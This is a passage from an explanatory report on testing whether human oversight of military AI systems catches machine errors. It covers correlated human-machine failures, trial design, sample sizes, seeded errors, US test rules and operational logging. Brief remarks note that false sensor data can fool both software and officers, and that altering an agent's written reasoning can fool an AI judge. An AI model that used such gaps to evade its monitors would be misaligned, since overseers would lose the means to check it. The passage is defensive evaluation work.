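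People often disagree on these questions, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the 51 may be defensible answers. The pattern is similar for bar-exam-style questions, which have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

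None of these tests involved jamming or deception. A decoy designed by an enemy to fool one leading model might well fool another, and a second model that receives the same false data as the officer is at the same disadvantage.

### Failures that only people share, and failures that only machines share

Software can also reduce the dependence between people's errors. As groups, the bridge team of the USS John S. McCain was short of sleep and the crew of the Vincennes expected an attack. Software does not get tired or feel pressure to please a captain, so it may be a more independent check on an exhausted crew than another exhausted sailor. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gave their own answers before seeing the AI's view. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the doctors' errors and the AI's cannot have overlapped completely.

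Human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on Kohli's measure, more than the models. But the human majority defined the right answer, so any mistake most people shared counted as correct, which biases the comparison towards making people look independent. The annotators also answered alone, unlike staff working under a forceful commander.

Manual working offers another kind of independence, because a computer crash does not disable paper methods. London's ambulance service introduced computerised dispatch in late October 1992. Early on November 4 the system locked up and the backup server failed to take over. Staff returned to paper and sent out ambulances by voice and telephone, and the official inquiry found that disruption was limited. But the failure came at a quiet hour, and staff had been using paper until nine days before. A headquarters that stopped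 using paper maps years ago cannot count on doing as well during a battle.

In a larger case, the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 locked computers across the National Health Service in England, and many staff worked with pen and paper. A 2019 analysis of hospital records by Ghafur and colleagues found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day that week, with no detectable change in mortality. Hospitals also cancelled thousands of appointments. Working by hand therefore preserved most of the service for a short time, partly because staff could postpone some work, whereas the response to a missile warning cannot be postponed.

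### A worked estimate

To measure joint failure directly, an armed force needs a set of cases in which it knows the right answer, the machine's answer, and the answer a person gave before seeing the machine's. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exercise has 2,000 such cases:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 1,740 | 160 | 1,900 |
| Machine wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
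| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The machine errs in 5% of cases and the person in 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, or ten of the 2,000. The table shows 40 such cases, or 2%, which is four times as many. When the machine is wrong, the person is right only 60% of the time, below the 90% catch rate that their overall accuracy alone would suggest.

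Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula that connects the joint error rate to the correlation r, where h and m are the error rates of the person and the machine:

joint error rate = h·m + r × √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

Solving it for the exercise gives r = 0.015 / 0.065, or about 0.23. Joint failures are four times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent, although many readers would call that correlation weak. With these error rates, r could not exceed 0.69 even if the person missed every machine error. Because the correlation is easy to misread when errors are rare, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is a better figure to report.

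Guo and colleagues also derive an approximate threshold for the correlation, above which no rule for combining the two answers could beat the better partner. The approximation holds only for partners who do little better than guessing. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula for joint errors holds at any level of accuracy.

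The estimate of four is uncertain. With 40 misses among 100 machine errors, the 95% confidence interval for the person's miss rate is about 31% to 50%, so joint failures could be three to five times the rate expected if the failures were independent.

Two further comparisons help to identify the cause. The first calculates the ratio separately for easy and hard cases, because difficulty alone can make two observers fail together. In Kohli's data, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. The second uses another table, filled in with the answers people give after seeing the machine's. If people now miss 60 of the machine's 100 errors instead of 40, the advice caused the extra 20. Changing the order of work might prevent those 20, but it would not prevent the original 40.

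Those 40 missed errors also need to be sorted by what caused them. Suppose 60 of the machine's 100 errors were random slips, of which the officer missed eight, and the other 40 came from false data, of which the officer missed 32. The miss rate is then 13% for random slips and 80% for errors caused by false data, so the overall rate of 40% is a poor guide to either. An enemy who learned to feed the system false data would push the overall rate towards 80%, even though neither the software nor the officer had got any worse.

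## How to test the claim so that it could fail

Supporters and critics of a human fallback have to agree on a forecast before the exercise starts, including the result that would prove it wrong. Otherwise, even a full table of joint failures may not settle the dispute, because supporters can point to the errors that officers caught and critics can point to the ones they missed.

### A forecast that its supporters can lose

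The claim that human oversight makes a system safer is too vague to be proved false. A testable forecast specifies the software version, the people, the task, the outcome and the size of the expected difference. For example, a force might want to field software that directs armed drones against vehicles. Supporters of a human fallback might predict that qualified operators who must approve each attack will cut wrong outcomes to 4% in a simulator where the software errs in 8% of cases. A wrong outcome is either an attack on an invalid target or an override that wrongly spares a valid one.

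The supporters also have to say what result would make them give up the claim. Failing to find a significant difference is too weak a condition, because a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. They should, instead, give up the claim if the 95% confidence interval for the benefit excludes the four percentage points they predicted. An interval from −2 to +3 points would mean the prediction had failed, one from +1 to +6 would support it, and one from −1 to +5 would leave the question open. An interval from +1 to +3 would show a real benefit that is smaller than predicted.

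Some results would narrow the claim without refuting it. If human approval helps when operators have five minutes but not when they have 30 seconds, the force can no longer cite it as a safeguard for fast engagements. If operators catch random errors but miss those caused by false data, approval is no safeguard against an enemy who uses deception. Critics should also commit to what result would change their view, for instance by agreeing to accept the fallback if it reduces harm even when the errors come from false data.

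### One trial in full

The trial varies four things, which gives 24 combinations.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Human role | No fallback, approval or takeover |
| Seeded errors | 2% or 8% of the software's outputs |
| Time per decision | 30 seconds or five minutes |
| Independent information | None, or live reports from a ground observer |

Without a fallback, the drones attack whatever the software selects while the crew does its other work. In the approval condition, an operator must release each attack. In the takeover condition, the drones act by themselves, but an operator can switch to manual control and break off the attack or carry it out by hand. All crews face the same scenarios with the same frozen version of the software. They also handle radio traffic, because people with nothing else to do are unusually good at spotting faults.

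Seeded errors are known faults that the testers plant. Half are random software errors. For the other half, the testers corrupt the sensor data, so the operator's screen shows the same false data that caused the software's error.

If only the operators received the ground observer's reports, any benefit from that extra source would look like a benefit of the human fallback. The software in the group without a fallback should therefore receive the reports too, if it can use them.

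Another group works under the approval rule and receives the same recommendations, including the errors, but is told on screen that they come from a human analyst. This comparison, which Tao's nuclear experiment lacked, shows whether operators put too much trust in software specifically or in any adviser who is usually right.

The testers measure the catch rate, wrongful overrides, delay and final harm. The figures below are invented results for 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 80 are wrong. In the harm score, a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a lost target.

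| Group | Wrong attacks | Targets lost to wrongful overrides | Targets lost to delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 80 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Approval | 24 | 16 | 40 | 296 |
| Takeover | 40 | 30 | 10 | 440 |

The forecast has to specify the outcome and the weights, because these results support three different verdicts on approval. Approval halves the number of wrong attacks and wrongful overrides, from 80 to 40. If we also count the 40 targets that escaped while operators were deciding, the total is 80 again, the same as with no fallback. If we weight the outcomes by harm, approval is 63% better than no fallback.

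The table also overstates the fallback's benefit, because real software should err less often than seeded software. If the software erred in only 1% of cases and operators behaved in the same way, harm per 1,000 proposed attacks would be 100 without a fallback and about 90 with approval. If the catch rate also fell from 70% to 50% because errors were rare, harm under approval would rise to about 110. Half the sessions therefore use the lower rate of seeded errors, to test whether operators become less watchful when errors are rare.

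The testers know the right answers because they wrote the scenarios, so they should not leave the scoring to another AI model. Richard and colleagues' review of tests for AI agents cites evidence that changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions can raise an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

### How many cases the trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of independent cases per group:

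n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For error rates of 8% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 cases per group.

A trial with 550 cases per group is better at detecting the predicted benefit than at ruling it out. If the fallback had no effect and both groups erred 8% of the time, the trial would have only about a 69% chance of ruling out that benefit. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 720 cases per group.

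Testing whether the benefit depends on time pressure requires a larger trial. Detecting a four-point difference between the benefit at five minutes and the benefit at 30 seconds takes about four times as many cases as detecting a four-point benefit overall. A force that cannot run that many cases should choose in advance the one or two questions of this kind that matter most.

Even if operators catch all of 300 independent seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be about 1%. When none are missed, dividing three by the number of errors gives the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate.

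All these figures assume independent cases, but cases judged by the same operator are not independent. A careless operator adds many misses at once. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per operator and ρ measures how much more alike one operator's results are than the results of different operators. If each operator judges 50 cases and ρ is only 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The 550 cases per group become about 1,900, which requires 38 operators, and the 720 become about 2,500, which requires 50. Giving each operator more cases reduces the number of operators needed by less and less, and with ρ at 0.05 that number cannot fall below 28 per group.

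The perfect score is weaker evidence for the same reason. If 20 operators each catch 15 seeded errors, the 300 successes count as only about 176 independent ones, and the upper limit for the miss rate rises from 1% to 1.7%. The value of ρ must come from another study, because results with no misses can't show how much operators differ. Tests of the machine have the same problem. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent's errors in one step carry over into later ones, so treating repeated runs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

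A trial needs fewer operators if each one works in every group, because it then compares people with themselves. But operators also improve with practice. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which people flew a simulated Rafale fighter six times. They flew without assistance, then with a simple autopilot, then with an AI system that offered to take over, and then repeated the sequence. They missed 33.3% of strikes without assistance, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI system.

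The published averages are consistent with eight flights in each mode, which would mean four pilots and as few as eight, three and two missed strikes across the three modes. The AI mode apparently came last in each round, when pilots had practised most. A full trial should randomise the order of the modes and include the simulator's automatic mode, in which the AI takes control by itself. The preliminary study left that mode out, so it cannot show whether the human pilot improved on the AI.

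### Seeded errors in daily service

Airports have long planted errors during normal work. Software inserts an artificial image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm or misses the image. Either way, the screener learns straight away that the image was artificial. This produces a running measure of performance and trains screeners on objects they may never see in a real bag.

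A headquarters could do the same with recommendations. If 20 officers each review 100 recommendations a day and one in 200 is a seeded error, they will review ten seeded errors a day, or 300 in a month. If the software itself errs 1% of the time, seeding raises the share of wrong recommendations only to about 1.5%, so officers would still be looking for something rare.

An officer who approves an artificial target might start a real attack, a danger that doesn't arise when a screener misses an artificial bomb. A separate safeguard would have to stop every seeded recommendation after the officer decides and before it reaches any weapon, and that safeguard could fail. Nuclear warning and air defence crews should therefore see seeded errors only on simulators or on equipment disconnected from weapons, to avoid another false alarm like the one a training tape caused in 1979.

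Seeding errors may also make officers reject good recommendations because they suspect a test, as Bainbridge's warning about deliberate failures implies. Comparing wrongful overrides before and after seeding begins would show whether this happens. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. If officers catch 90% of seeded errors but only 50% of the real errors that later come to light, the seeded ones are too easy to spot.

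### The Dutch method for measuring meaningful human control

People debating autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", but the term has no agreed definition or test. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 2025) proposes three measures. Subjective control is how much people feel in control, normative control is how closely the team's decisions follow external guidelines, and moral control is how closely those decisions reflect the person's own values.

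Twenty-one people without medical training took part in a trial of the measures in February 2021, playing a doctor in a pandemic. In each round, they had to assign 16 patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or home treatment. They worked first alone and then, in random order, with software that advised them, software that handled some of the patients, and software that decided where every patient went according to instructions given in advance.

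People's ratings of their own control and their satisfaction with the decisions did not differ significantly between these arrangements, even though the software made every decision in one of them. An officer's report of feeling in control is therefore weak evidence that they were. According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control when the software advised them or handled some of the patients, but this conclusion rests on the other measures.

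Normative control varied with the arrangement. Overall, 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. The share was highest when the person and the software divided the patients, and it was higher with advice than when either decided alone. The number of simulated patients who survived also depended on the arrangement. The measure of moral control failed because people's decisions were unrelated to the values they had stated beforehand.

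The result for advice doesn't establish that a human with the final say improves on the machine, because the experiment changed the machine along with the human role. The advice came from early data about other patients, while the autonomous software also applied each participant's stated values. Van den Bosch and colleagues also point out that a team may follow guidelines by coincidence, without the human controlling anything.

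A military version could keep the normative measure and improve the scoring. In the Dutch study, one experienced ambulance nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant who saved a bed for someone sicker might therefore have appeared to break the guidelines. Several experts should see the whole situation and score each decision without knowing whether a person or a machine made it.

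### What US test rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the main US rules for testing such systems in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected limits, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. Each test strategy must include plans for evaluating human-machine teaming and for monitoring changes that may require new tests. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed no amendments to the manual in July 2026.

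These rules would justify the trial described above but do not require it. The manual sets no minimum catch rate and does not require a comparison with the machine acting alone. A programme could probably comply by showing that operators noticed some of the faults, without showing that their interventions did more good than harm.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the chatbots and language models that now summarise intelligence and draft plans.

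Department of Defense guidance acknowledges part of the problem. The *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's reliability) among the areas where testing is critical. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

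According to Richard and colleagues, AI agents weaken the testing assumption that a human operator can serve as a control, with an accurate understanding of the system and enough awareness, authority and time to intervene. Testers who assume this take for granted much of what a trial of the fallback should test. Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap in the evidence, and closing it would require experiments on people.

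Political pressure may leave less time for such experiments. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the presidential memorandum behind the current revision of the autonomous weapons directive aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted human judgment.

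The Pentagon division that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines is also short of staff. KJZZ reports that it had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Four of the ten project officials in the same audit said their project's requirements did not align with those guidelines. In a separate review of weapon testing, GAO, the congressional auditor, recommended that the department's policies require continuing input from the people who will use the weapons. The department fully accepted seven of that review's 13 recommendations.

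### Secrecy, rare events and changing software

Armed forces have a good reason to keep results secret. An enemy who learned that operators miss 80% of errors caused by false data would know how to attack. But secrecy need not prevent a fair test. The force can give its forecast to a cleared evaluator outside the programme and publish a digital fingerprint of the document, so that any later change could be detected. The evaluator can then tell legislators whether the forecast failed, without describing the faults. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, which is a drawback.

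Rare events are harder to test. Showing that operators miss fewer than one false nuclear warning in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent tests without a miss, and showing fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Testers can study single steps instead, such as whether a watch officer checks a second sensor, but they cannot plant an error that nobody has imagined. The best response is for a force to claim only that its crews caught a certain share of specified faults under specified conditions. If it cannot test the fallback against the rarest disasters, it cannot present it as proven protection against them.

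Operators who know that they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual. Seeding errors unannounced during normal shifts reduces this effect, but any extra alertness that remains should raise the catch rate. A poor catch rate in a test is therefore strong evidence against the fallback, while a good one is only modest evidence for it. Operators looking for planted faults may also reject more correct outputs, so the test may overstate how often they wrongly override the system.

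Trial results become less relevant if the software changes afterward. A model can change many times in a year, and an AI agent that stores information from past work can change even without an update. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest that test evidence should expire under conditions set in advance. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the tested system, feed it a sample of the inputs that the working system receives, and compare the two.

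If the two copies diverge too far, the force should repeat at least the part of the trial that measures catch rates and wrongful overrides. Nobody has yet established how much divergence is too much. The force could start by retesting after every major update and use the results to learn which changes affect its operators.

### What to record in real operations

Trials cannot reproduce everything about war, so a force also needs records from real use. Five items are the minimum.

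| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Advice | The exact recommendation, the software version and the time it appeared |
| Evidence seen | The sources the officer opened, and those available but left unopened |
| Time taken | The time from the recommendation to the decision, and the last moment when an order could have taken effect |
| Decision | The officer's first judgment, the final decision and the reason for any rejection |
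| Later-established truth | What was really at the site, how the force found out and when |

Since approval rates alone reveal so little, Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why.

Systems that allow takeover need a record of who was in control at each moment. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a theoretical paper about healthcare and public administration, proposes a register of who held authority, what triggered a change, what explanation the software gave and what action followed. A similar log on the bridge of the USS John S. McCain would have shown each transfer of steering and whether anyone had intended it.

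The test needs a record of the system's actual state from a source outside the system. The same paper describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its operators trusted the display and had no way to tell that the machine was in an unsafe state. A log copied from the display would have contained the same wrong readings.

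A force cannot investigate every site, but it can investigate a random sample. Suppose that officers approve 9,500 of 10,000 recommendations and reject 500, and that investigators check 200 from each group. They find that 4 of the approved recommendations (2%) and 120 of the rejected ones (60%) were wrong. Applied to all 10,000 recommendations, these rates imply that officers approved 190 wrong recommendations and stopped 300, a catch rate of about 61%. Officers also rejected 200 of the 9,510 correct recommendations, a wrongful override rate of about 2%. Total error fell from 4.9% before their review to 3.9% after it.

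Most of the uncertainty in the catch rate comes from the approvals. Four errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 5%, so the catch rate could be between about 39% and 85%. If investigators checked 2,000 approvals and found 40 errors, the range would narrow to about 54% to 69%. The sample of rejections has to include sites that the force never attacked, and investigators have to find out what was there.
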